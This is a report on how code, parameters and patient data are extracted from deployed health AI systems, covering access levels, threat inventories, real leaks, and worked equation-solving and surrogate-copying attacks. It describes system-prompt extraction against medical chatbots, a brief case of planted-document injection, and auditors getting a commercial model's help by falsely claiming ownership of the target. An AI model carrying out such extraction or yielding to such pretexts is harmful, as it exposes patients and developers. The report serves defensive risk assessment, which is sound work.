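# Extracting code, parameters and patient information from deployed health AI systems: attacks and defences by level of access

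## What a health AI system contains and what the three levels of access mean

A health AI system is software that uses a trained model to help with medical work, such as reading an X-ray, estimating a patient's risk of disease or summarizing a chart. Companies, hospitals and universities build these systems, and clinicians and patients use them through record software, websites, phone apps and medical devices. A working system contains commercial information its owner wants to keep private, such as the program code and the numbers the model learned in training. It can also contain private patient information, because a model can retain details of the records it was trained on, and many newer systems read live medical records.

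What an attacker can take from a health AI system depends on how much of it they can access. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. With gray-box access, they can also see some internals, such as the model's design. With white-box access, they have the model's files.

### The parts of a deployed system

Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, trained a research model to detect disease in chest X-rays, using front-facing images from CheXpert, a public X-ray collection. In a clinic, a system like this would first run preprocessing code, which crops and resizes the image, adjusts its brightness and, ideally, blanks out any patient name printed on the film. Hospitals often run a name-removal step, but Hartley and colleagues point out that it can fail.

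The cleaned image then goes to the model, which has two parts. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation there are, what each one does and how they connect. Hartley and colleagues used DenseNet121, a published architecture. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers used in the calculations, and they determine the outputs. Two hospitals can use the same architecture but have quite different models because they trained them on different patients' data.

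The model outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each possible finding, and a threshold turns that score into an answer. If the developer sets the threshold for pneumonia at 0.7, the system flags a score of 0.74 but not a score of 0.65. The clinician may see only the flag. Choosing a threshold means trading missed cases against false alarms, so a well-tuned threshold is itself a small piece of know-how.

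Training sets the parameters. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the model and computes a loss, which measures how far the scores were from the correct labels. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (new value = old value − step size × gradient), then repeats the cycle with another batch. Each step depends on the records in the batch, so the finished parameters can carry traces of individual patients. The gradients carry more direct traces, which is a problem for federated learning, where hospitals keep their data and share only model updates. Software can also compute a gradient for the input instead of the parameters, as some explanation tools do to show which pixels most affected the score.

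Partway through its calculation, the model represents the image as a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs tend to get similar lists, so developers often store embeddings to search for related images or documents.

A clinical chatbot has more parts. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an assistant that Duke University's health system built into its record software. When a clinician types a question about one patient, Scout searches that patient's notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports, then writes an answer with a citation for each claim. It is a chatbot only in a narrow sense, since it keeps no memory of the previous question.

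The text box connects users to a large language model, to which Duke added a system prompt, code and logs. The system prompt consists of hidden text instructions that a developer gives a language model before the user's first message. The code fetches records and has to check which patients' records each user may see. The logs include prompts and responses, which Duke sends to an index reserved for protected health information. In 11 months, 2,635 people ran 80,465 tasks on the records of 37,002 patients. The language model probably runs outside Duke's premises, since Yeh and colleagues estimated their costs from the prices of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service.

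Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made the opposite choice and has run its assistant since September 2026 on a single server inside its closed network (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026, *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*). The model is Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion parameters in 595 gigabytes of files. A thief would gain very little by copying those files, because the developer, Moonshot AI, has already published them. The hospital's own material consists of the system prompt, the tools, a library of 7,954 document files, and the staff's saved procedures and past conversations. Enda and colleagues also removed the stored embeddings that came with the original software and search documents by matching text instead, so the system has no stored embeddings to leak.

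In both designs, patient records connected to the model need to be considered separately from its training data. The Hokkaido assistant cannot yet read patient records directly and works from exported files. *EHR-MCP* (2025) gave the language model GPT-4.1 tools for querying the record database at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. A leak through such a connection exposes patients who may not be in the training data. Changing how the model is trained would not prevent this kind of leak, which calls for ordinary access control.

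### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

Black-box access reveals more when the model returns confidence scores rather than only labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) defines query access as the ability to submit queries and receive predictions, either labels or model confidences. Scores of 0.71 and 0.99 both produce the label "pneumonia" at a threshold of 0.7, but an attacker who sees the scores also learns that the first image is close to the model's dividing line. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for rating such risks, lists "score-based" and "decision-based" (label-only) attacks separately. Withholding scores makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, because researchers have also designed attacks that need only labels. For a chatbot, plain text corresponds to a label, and the probability that some services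 also return for each word corresponds to a score.

Gray-box access covers everything between only being able to query the system and having a full copy of it. The attacker might know the architecture, receive a heat map with each diagnosis, obtain stored embeddings, or take part in federated training and see the updates.

White-box access means having the model's files, including the parameters and usually the code. An attacker with these files can run the model privately, and so can do whatever a black-box attacker can, without query limits or monitoring. According to NIST, this case is worth studying even where it seems unlikely, because it tests a system against the worst plausible adversary.

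| Access | Chest X-ray classifier | Clinical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, label only | "Pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" | The written answer |
| Black-box, with scores | A score for each finding | The answer plus word probabilities |
| Gray-box | Architecture, heat maps, embeddings or training updates | Architecture, stored embeddings or training updates |
| White-box | Parameter file, usually with preprocessing code and thresholds | Parameter files, usually with the code that runs them |

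These levels apply to components, so one attacker can have different levels of access to different parts of the same product. Anyone has white-box access to Kimi K2.6. Staff at Hokkaido University Hospital have black-box access to the assistant built on it, and outsiders have no access to that assistant. Similarly, a phone app may store its classifier's parameters on the device and its patient database on a remote server.

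### Why the same label means different things in different papers

Researchers use the names for these access levels inconsistently, which changes what a result means. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Its examples of gray-box attackers include one who has the model's parameters but not its training data. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), however, a gray-box attacker may know the architecture or some of the training data but lacks full access to the parameters.

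Hartley and colleagues depart furthest from the common usage, because their labels describe what the tester knows about the training data. They wanted to test whether an image model had retained a detail that appeared once in that data, such as a patient's name. In their "white box" setting, the tester has the training set and the diagnosis attached to the named image. The "grey box" tester lacks the diagnosis, and the "black box" tester lacks both. Yet even in the "black box" setting, they say an attacker "has obtained a neural network model". Their test compares the model's output probabilities on images with and without the name, so it could run on a stolen model file or through any interface that returns those probabilities. Their "black box" setting therefore includes attackers who hold the model itself, whom the usual sense of the term excludes.

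The term "black-box" is also used inconsistently. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. It found the term applied to services that return only a label, services that also return a counterfactual (a similar input that would have received a different answer), and services that return the full input gradient. These outputs reveal very different amounts about the model. If a simple linear model computes its score as w·x + b, where x is the input and w the list of weights, then the gradient with respect to x is w itself. A single query therefore reveals every weight, even though the operator never released the parameters.

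Oksuz and colleagues separate the attacker's knowledge of the model from the information available through the interface. They describe an attack by six items: its goal, what the attacker knows about the model, the form of the predictions, how the attacker obtains any explanations, the outside data available and the number of queries allowed. These items are a useful checklist for reading any claim that an attack "works in the black-box setting".

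*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), another survey and the broadest on healthcare, makes a related distinction between an attacker's knowledge and capability. Knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box. Capability covers whether the attacker can control the training data, inputs or model, send queries, or obtain explanations. One of the survey's own experiments shows why both are needed. In it, an attacker who cannot access a medical assistant's system prompt or parameters may still be able to make it leak sensitive data by planting text in a document it will later read, so considering knowledge alone would understate the threat.

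From here on, the labels refer to the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who holds the model's files has white-box access even without the training data, because patient information from that data is often what the attacker wants. A service that returns explanations, embeddings or gradients gives gray-box access, even if it hides its parameters. Outside knowledge, such as a set of X-rays from similar patients, is separate from access and can strengthen an attack at any level. Knowing how developers turn raw data into the features a model trains on can also help the attacker, and NIST considers the assumption of such knowledge important in applications such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

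### What attackers try to take

An attacker may target four things: code and instructions, parameters, behaviour, and information about the patients behind the training data. These differ in who is harmed if they are extracted and in what protects them. Theft of code from a server or a phone is largely a conventional security problem, and NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional security taxonomies. However, a user may be able to extract hidden instructions through conversation with the system. In Duke's security review, testers used an unusual character substitution to extract more of Scout's instructions than its developers had intended, and the developers fixed the problem before the wider launch.

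An attacker can reproduce a model's behaviour without learning its parameters. The copied behaviour may be enough for a competitor who wants a free product.

Four terms recur in the research on these targets.

Model extraction means using a model's answers or hardware to recover its parameters or to train a copy that behaves like it. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes the usual method, in which an attacker collects thousands of input-output pairs and trains a copy, called a surrogate model, on them.

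Membership inference means working out whether a person's record was used to train a model. That fact alone can reveal private information. As NIST notes, if everyone in a medical study has a rare disease, learning that someone took part reveals that they have it.

Model inversion means using a model to infer a hidden attribute of a person or to reconstruct inputs typical of its training data. According to NIST, the reconstructed images resemble the training images but are not direct copies.

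Memorization is a model's retention of details specific to individual training records, rather than general patterns. It is a property of the model, not an attack, but it partly explains why some attacks can recover training records.

One attack can also enable another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies extraction as a model-to-model threat, and inversion and membership inference as model-to-data threats. Wang and Luan add that a successful extraction can enable the other two, because the attacker can study the copy for as long as they like. A developer who regards copying as a purely commercial risk may therefore underestimate it.

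### How unevenly researchers have studied healthcare

Most security research on healthcare AI concerns attacks other than those covered in this report. The December 2026 revision of a review by Chang and colleagues, first published in September 2024, surveys 109 works. About 39 percent deal with evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, and about 7 percent with attacks on availability, which stop a system from working properly. The review's table of attacks has columns for membership inference, model inversion and data reconstruction, but none for model extraction. Evidence on copying medical models has to come from individual studies and from research outside medicine.

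Coverage is just as uneven across medical fields. Diagnosis from images accounts for about 36 percent of the works and disease risk prediction for about 2 percent, and the attacks listed for risk prediction are all evasion attacks. The focus on images partly matches the market, since by the review's figures radiology makes up 76 percent of the medical AI products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, but it matches daily practice less well. When Chang and colleagues questioned 106 healthcare practitioners, most of the AI use reported was in routine tasks, and relatively few respondents had used AI for medical imaging.

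Defences look more balanced, with 16 of the 35 listed works addressing confidentiality. Chang and colleagues found no published attack on surgical robots or on AI that guides surgeons during operations. They suggest that researchers, like attackers, may have trouble obtaining these proprietary systems. The lack of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that such systems would withstand one.

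## Working out who can reach a system and what harm would follow

Before testing for extraction, an assessor needs an inventory of every place the model runs. For each place, the inventory should list who can reach the model, what they see, how many queries they can make and what outside data they could hold.

The inventory should include outside data because some attacks can't work without it. In *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), TUM's summary of a *Nature* study of membership inference, co-author Georg Kaissis says an attacker needs access to the model, the data record in question, and computers running models built on the same type of data. A query interface gives an attacker access to the model, but the record has to come from elsewhere.

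However, attackers may be able to buy the record. TrendAI's *The Cybercriminal Underground*, a security vendor's study of 7,779 forum posts and 21,813 dark web listings over 12 months, describes a trade in stolen medical information that is spreading to medical images. An assessor should allow for the possibility that outsiders hold patient records.

### A worked example

The product in this example is invented. A company sells a chest X-ray classifier in three forms:

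- Through the cloud interface, customers send an image and receive a score for each finding. Each account can send 1,000 images a day.
- On the hospital server, the hospital runs its own copy. Radiologists see a label and a heat map.
- The phone app stores the same model on the phone, so that it works without an internet connection, and shows only a label. Anyone can download it.

The app gives everyone in the table below the same access. Through the screen, that access is black-box and label-only, but anyone who can recover the model file from the phone has white-box access. The table covers the other two forms.

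| Who | Cloud interface | Hospital server | Outside data they could hold | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | None | None, but sees the result | Their own X-rays | Learning whether the company used their records |
| Clinician | Black-box with scores | Gray-box (heat maps) | Their patients' records | Finding images that produce a billable diagnosis |
| Hospital administrator | Black-box with scores, plus account keys | White-box | The hospital's image archive | Avoiding licence fees |
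| Cloud provider | White-box | None | Little, if it keeps to its contracts | Curiosity |
| Insurer | None, unless it becomes a customer | None | Members' claims and diagnoses | Pricing or refusing cover |
| Competitor | Black-box with scores, if it can open an account | None | Its own X-ray collection | Building a cheaper product |
| Intruder | That of the account they take over | The same, up to white-box | Stolen or purchased records | Extortion or resale |

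At the cloud interface's limit of 1,000 images a day, a competitor with one account could collect 30,000 scored images in a month, well above the thousands that RAND describes as usual for training a copy. The app is an easier target because it contains the same parameters and sets no limit on queries, so the cloud limit protects the model very little. When several products share a model, its exposure depends on the least protected product.

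The survey by Chang and colleagues has a similar list of attackers. It describes practitioners as usually having black-box access, and cloud providers as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they run the model correctly but may look at what they hold. Insurers and similar organisations may have the strongest financial incentives but little access, so Chang and colleagues expect them to work with other attackers. For example, an insurer with claims data and a clinician with a login could do more together than alone.

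That list leaves out competitors and hospital administrators. Many of the motives it gives are for changing a result, as when a patient fakes a positive finding to move up a surgery waiting list. Competitors deserve more attention when the threat is extraction, and they are the defendants in the best-known lawsuits.

Real products have more parts than the invented one. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, describe an insulin-dosing app that runs some components on the phone and others either locally or in the cloud. They examined 15 devices and judged 11 vulnerable to false data fed in through connected equipment, such as an image-archive server or an eye camera sold with a Windows 7 computer. Their study was about wrong predictions rather than theft, but connected equipment could also help an intruder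 reach the model's files, so the inventory should include it.

### How an attacker gains more access

The inventory describes normal access, but an attacker can gain a higher level of access with a stolen login, a leaked key, a badly configured server or a copy of the model.

A stolen login gives an outsider the same access as its owner. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service for clinicians, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get past the limits on non-medical use, then sent dozens of inputs crafted to make the system reveal how it worked. In the complaint's introduction, reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI trade secret case* (2025), OpenEvidence says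 Pathway's goal was to obtain the full system prompt and build a "copycat" product.

These are a competitor's allegations. Pathway called the suit an attempt to thwart competition "based solely on speculation", according to Law360's summary, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same claims in another suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Doximity has asked the judge to dismiss the case against it.

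Leaked keys can be worse than stolen logins, because one key may give access to an entire system. In May 2026, the company behind LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, accidentally published a file containing a master key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, then released a version of the tool that stole users' credentials. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. A hospital that uses such a tool faces the same risk, although the case isn't specific to healthcare.

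Some attackers already have the access they need. HealthExec (2026) reports that a fired employee of Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, stole records on 1.3 million patients of Geisinger Health in Pennsylvania and pleaded guilty. Geisinger and Nuance agreed to a $5 million settlement. An inventory should therefore cover vendors' staff and record when each person's access ends.

An attacker with only black-box access to a target model can train a surrogate model to copy it, without breaking in. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate and can compute its gradients offline. Images that fool the surrogate may also fool the target, a property called transferability. But the surrogate is an imperfect substitute for the target's model file, because it has different parameters and learned about the original patients only indirectly, through the target's answers.

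### The mistake of testing only the public interface

It is a common mistake to conclude that a system is secure because its chatbot refuses to answer probing questions. Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, audited a live patient chatbot that drew its answers from a small library of documents. They first asked for the system prompt in eight ways, including translation requests and role-play, and the chatbot generally deflected them.

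They then used an ordinary browser's built-in tools to inspect the traffic between the web page and the server. Each question triggered a request containing the system prompt, the names of the models and the search settings. Without logging in, they could also reconstruct all eight documents in the library and retrieve the 1,000 most recent patient conversations. According to its published description, the chatbot did not store chat histories.

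The developers had put sensitive settings in the part of the system that runs on the user's device, so better refusals from the language model would not have helped. The auditors found the weakness with help from a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, after falsely telling it that they had built the chatbot. It did not refuse any of their requests. They reported the problem in April 2026, and the application went offline for repairs.

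This is one anonymous system, so it can't show how common the problem is. A similar but much larger exposure occurred at Unimed, a healthcare cooperative. Cybernews researchers found an open server carrying patients' messages to Unimed's AI chatbot and to human doctors. They intercepted more than 140,000 messages and estimated that at least 14 million could have passed through the server, according to TechRadar's *World’s largest healthcare cooperative leaks millions of patient-doctor messages*.

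### Documented leaks in 2025 and 2026

The largest alleged theft of health-related AI models is from the drug company Novo Nordisk, involving research models more than clinical products. In June 2026, an extortion group called FulcrumSec said it had spent more than two months in the company's networks and taken source code, trial data and information about internal AI models. The group had demanded $25 million, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). It said it kept finding new credentials even after the company noticed the breach, according to pharmaphorum's *Hacking ring seeks to extort Novo Nordisk after cyberattack*.

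FulcrumSec later published a second batch of files. It says the batch contains 30 AI models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of microscope images, according to Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*.

Novo Nordisk's *Incident update* acknowledges only that someone accessed a limited number of internal systems without authorisation and copied non-public data, including personal data. The company has neither confirmed nor denied that AI models were stolen, according to Security Affairs' *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*. Reuters could not immediately verify the posted data, although a researcher who tracks FulcrumSec told the agency that the group's claims are usually genuine.

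Confirmed incidents at AI vendors mostly involve patient records. Xsolis, which sells AI software for managing hospital cases, discovered a phishing attack in January 2026. *Healthcare AI firm Xsolis discloses breach affecting nearly 1.4 million patients* (teiss) reports that the attack exposed Social Security numbers and medical records, with no evidence of misuse so far. In October, *Vendor Key Leak Puts Data of 238,000 Denver Health Plan Members at Risk* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a leaked access key at the vendor SquareML could have opened a database of personal and health information.

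| Case | What leaked | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous patient chatbot | System prompt, settings, documents, conversations | Auditors retrieved them |
| Unimed | Patients' messages | Researchers intercepted them |
| Xsolis | Patient records | Company disclosed the breach |
| SquareML | Possibly health plan records | Health plan disclosed possible exposure |
| Novo Nordisk | Personal data; allegedly code and models | Company confirmed copying of data, not of models |
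| OpenEvidence | Allegedly its system prompt | Competitors contest the claims |

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a clinical model's parameters. A company may not notice such a theft or may choose not to announce it, but it often has to report breaches of patient data. The Doctronic case, covered with the tests of generative models, also concerns hidden instructions.

### From a leak to a harm

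Lost investment is the most direct harm from stolen code or parameters. In 2020 a seller asked 4 bitcoin, then roughly $30,000, for what they said was the source code of Huiying Medical's AI system for detecting COVID-19 on lung scans. Huawei was selling the system for $50,000 a month, according to Security Affairs' *Bad actor sells Huiying Medical Technology’s source code for AI-assisted COVID-19 detection*. A competitor might obtain such work cheaply at that price, but the offer doesn't prove that anyone bought the code or that Huiying lost sales. A leaked system prompt may also lose its legal protection. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether a prompt can still be a trade secret if the model freely discloses it.

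An attacker with stolen parameters, or a good surrogate, can also search offline for inputs that fool the model. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on medical models many times. The harm to patients remains hypothetical in this evidence. Mitra and colleagues list wrong treatment and death as potential results of false data, but they base this on an analysis of devices rather than on actual attacks.

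The evidence that attacks could disclose a diagnosis is stronger. The TUM researchers attacked models built on seven medical datasets. The attacks failed for a large proportion of the records, but they linked some patients to a model with near-100 percent certainty. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, such a link also suggests that the patient has cancer. These were experiments and did not expose real patients. The chatbot audit did find real patients' medical questions, although the records contained no direct identifiers.

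Discrimination by an insurer is still a hypothetical harm. Moritz Knolle, the *Nature* study's first author, imagines a former cancer patient who gave data to research and later pays a higher premium because an attacker discovered this and the insurer found out. This would require an attacker who already holds the patient's record, a record that doesn't itself reveal the illness, and an insurer willing to use the information. Anyone prepared to deal in stolen data could probably learn more by buying medical records directly. The risk is most plausible when the attacker has an uninformative record, such as a routine blood test, and the model covers a single disease.

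Madrid-García and Rujas showed that the chatbot broke its privacy promise, and they argue that such failures can make patients less willing to disclose symptoms. They did not survey the chatbot's users, so loss of trust is plausible but unmeasured in this case.

### Ranking the tests

An assessor can use the inventory and the harms to decide what to test first. A simple method is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply them. The scores below are judgments about the invented classifier.

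| Test | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for exposed keys, open databases and old accounts | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Recover the model file from the phone app | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Train a copy through the cloud interface | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Test for membership inference, using the app's model file | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Extract information from the heat maps | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary security failures come first because they account for most of the confirmed leaks and can expose identifiable patients. Recovering the file from the app is nearly as likely, since anyone can download it, but the main loss is commercial. Membership inference is rated low for likelihood because the attacker needs the patient's record and models of their own, and none of the leaks above involved it, but high for severity because a patient can't take back a disclosed diagnosis.

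Published research can help estimate the likelihood of an attack. Chang and colleagues suggest looking for attacks on similar data and models, and assuming that if a harder attack works, an easier one probably will too. For example, if an attacker can reconstruct training records, membership inference should also succeed. They call this assumption a hypothesis that needs testing. Severity should reflect the most exposed patients rather than the average, because the TUM team found that average results had hidden the people at greatest risk.

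Buyers will often have to do this work themselves. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration, and found that over 65 percent described no security risk assessment or an inadequate one. Some manufacturers may have done more than they published, so a buyer should ask for the full assessment.

Changes to the product also change the ranking. If the invented company removed the model from its phone app, training a copy through the cloud interface would become the competitor's easiest option, and the 1,000-image limit would start to matter.

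## Testing whether a model can be copied through its query interface, and limiting the risk

An attacker who can only send queries can copy a model either by solving for its parameters, treating each answer as an equation, or by training a surrogate that behaves like it. Solving for the parameters is easy for the simple formulas behind many risk scores but still hard for large neural networks. Surrogate training works on almost any model, but the copy is imperfect.

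### Recovering a risk score exactly

A logistic risk score multiplies each patient feature by a weight, adds a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability p. Anyone can reverse the conversion with the formula log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the intercept. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the weights and intercept. A model with d features has d + 1 of these unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover them all, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

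With two features, three queries are enough:

| Input | Returned probability | log(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | w1 + b = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | w2 + b = 0 |

The solution is b = −2, w1 = 1 and w2 = 2, and the attacker can now score any patient without the service.

Rounding the answers changes little. With two decimals, the service returns 0.12, 0.27 and 0.50, and the attacker gets b = −1.99, w1 = 1.00 and w2 = 1.99. With one decimal, the estimates are much worse (−2.20, 1.35 and 2.20), but the attacker can send more queries and fit the weights that best match all the answers. Rounding causes the largest errors near 0 and 1. A risk of 0.004 becomes 0.00, which the formula can't convert, so the attacker would choose inputs with mid-range scores.

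A service that returns only labels reveals less than one that returns probabilities. Suppose it reports "high risk" only when p is at least 0.5. The attacker keeps the first feature at 0 and raises the second until the answer flips, which happens at 1. They then keep the second at 0 and raise the first until the answer flips at 2. These two points fix the dividing line, so the attacker knows that w2 is twice w1 and that b is −2 times w1. They still don't know the scale of the weights, because weights of 1 and 2 with an intercept of −2 give the same line as weights of 10 and 20 with an intercept of −20. The attacker can therefore reproduce every label without knowing the probabilities. Each flip also takes several queries to find. Ten queries, each halving the interval, narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

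Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this equation-solving attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained two-class logistic models on public datasets, including one on breast cancer with 10 features and one on diabetes with 8. Copying each model took d + 1 queries, 41 on average, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. When the attack used only labels, recovering the models exactly took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many. In a related test on models with several classes, rounding the output probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it but left it far more effective than an attack using labels alone.

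A company that sells a logistic score and returns probabilities should therefore assume that any customer can work out the formula if they know which features the model uses and how the software prepares them. The customer can query the model with the records of d + 1 sufficiently different real patients instead of invented ones.

Some models' parameters include training records. Kernel logistic regression, for example, scores a new input by comparing it with stored training examples. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model of this type and, by solving the equations, recovered recognisable images of individual handwritten digits from the training set. Copying a patient-risk model of this type could expose patients' records directly.

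### How far exact recovery of neural networks has come

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. As an input changes gradually, the network's output follows straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker looks for a bend and measures the slope on each side. The difference between the slopes gives that unit's weights, up to a scaling factor and a sign. The attacker then works out the sign and repeats the process layer by layer.

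*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2020 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who treated model extraction as a form of code-breaking. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) cites later work that extracted a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that earlier methods failed on deeper networks because they were incomplete as well as slow, and presented fixes that made complete extraction practical on much deeper networks.

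Those attacks use numeric outputs, but *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced a method that needs only the predicted labels. Its running time was meant to grow polynomially with network size. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, and that finding inputs that switch it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They also proposed a way around this problem.

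In September 2026, the same researchers extracted trained networks using only the labels the networks returned (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). The networks were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and classified small pictures of digits or clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 percent of inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, so the figure doesn't show how well the copies would do on real pictures.

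Most of this work assumes that the attacker knows the architecture. Liu and colleagues removed that assumption for convolutional networks, a standard type for medical images. Each unit in these networks takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The pattern of zeros reveals the patch size and other features of the design. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, whether or not it returned numeric outputs.

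The newest result concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered one complete block with up to 1.05 million parameters. A language model stacks many such blocks. Extracting the largest blocks took about 268,000 to 368,000 queries, and the copies' outputs differed from the originals' by less than 1 percent, even when the target used low-precision arithmetic. However, the weights were random rather than trained. The attacker could also feed in arbitrary lists of numbers and read the block's full numeric output, neither of which is possible through a chatbot's text box.

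None of these targets was a deployed clinical model. At the invented X-ray company's limit of 1,000 queries a day, 268,000 queries would take about nine months. An image service that crops, resizes and rounds pixel values would probably hide the tiny changes these attacks rely on. But the field is moving quickly, and Zheng and colleagues published on December 3, 2026, so an assessor should check for newer results before ruling out exact recovery.

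*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that two networks can make the same predictions with different parameters. An attacker who only needs the predictions can therefore train a surrogate without recovering the parameters.

### How an attacker copies behaviour

Copying behaviour takes four steps:

1. The attacker collects unlabelled images, ideally of the same kind that the target analyses.
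2. They send the images to the target and save its answers.
3. They train a surrogate on the images, using the target's answers as the correct labels.
4. They test the surrogate on images that they didn't use in training.

The test should report both accuracy and agreement. Accuracy is the share of images the copy diagnoses correctly. Agreement is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose a yes-or-no model gets 90 of 100 images right and its copy gets 77 right. If the copy repeats all 10 of the original's mistakes, the two agree on 87 images. If it repeats none, they agree on 67. A competitor cares mostly about accuracy, but someone using the copy to find inputs that fool the original needs high agreement.

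Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. Every paper that compared confidence scores with labels found that the scores produced better copies. The team then ran 180 variations of a label-only attack on each of three classifiers of everyday pictures. The copies reproduced the targets' correct answers much better than the targets' mistakes. A more accurate product is therefore easier to copy faithfully, at least for an attacker with good data.

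### Copying ultrasound classifiers with 5,000 queries

In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could copy two ultrasound classifiers using only the labels they returned. The attacker could send 5,000 images. The main target was RadFormer, a published model for detecting gallbladder cancer, built with a dataset of 1,255 images from 218 patients. The attacker had 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos to draw queries from.

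Most copying methods train only on the images that the attacker queried. Raj and colleagues' method, QueryWise, also uses the rest. It involves three models:

- The anchor trains on the queried frames and the target's labels, and then stays fixed.
- The student becomes the final copy. On queried frames, it learns from the target's labels and the anchor's probabilities. On the other frames, it learns from probabilities supplied by the anchor and the teacher, and ignores frames on which the anchor isn't at least 95 percent confident.
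- The teacher starts as a copy of the anchor and slowly follows the student. After each batch, its new parameters are 99.9 percent its old ones and 0.1 percent the student's.

The probabilities help because they contain more information than labels. A score of 60 percent benign and 40 percent malignant indicates that the two classes look alike in that frame, which the label "benign" would leave out. The teacher changes slowly to limit how much one unusual batch affects the student.

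The table compares some of the copies with the original and two radiologists. DeiT and ResNet50 are standard neural network designs for images. All figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.16 | – | 92.86 | 90.00 |
| DeiT, trained on random queries only | 71.31 | 74.59 | 78.57 | 81.25 |
| DeiT, with QueryWise | 77.05 | 77.05 | 90.00 | 76.00 |
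| ResNet50, with QueryWise and varied queries | 72.95 | 80.33 | 81.00 | 79.00 |
| Radiologist A | 70.00 | – | 70.70 | 87.30 |
| Radiologist B | 68.30 | – | 73.20 | 81.10 |

The most accurate copy had accuracy and agreement of both 77.05 percent. A different copy had the highest agreement, 80.33 percent. QueryWise improved accuracy by 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points in all five comparisons with its own anchor.

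Raj and colleagues stress that the best copy beat both radiologists. This result shows that a cheaply made copy can do well on a benchmark, which might help a dishonest seller, but it is weak evidence that the copy is better than a radiologist.

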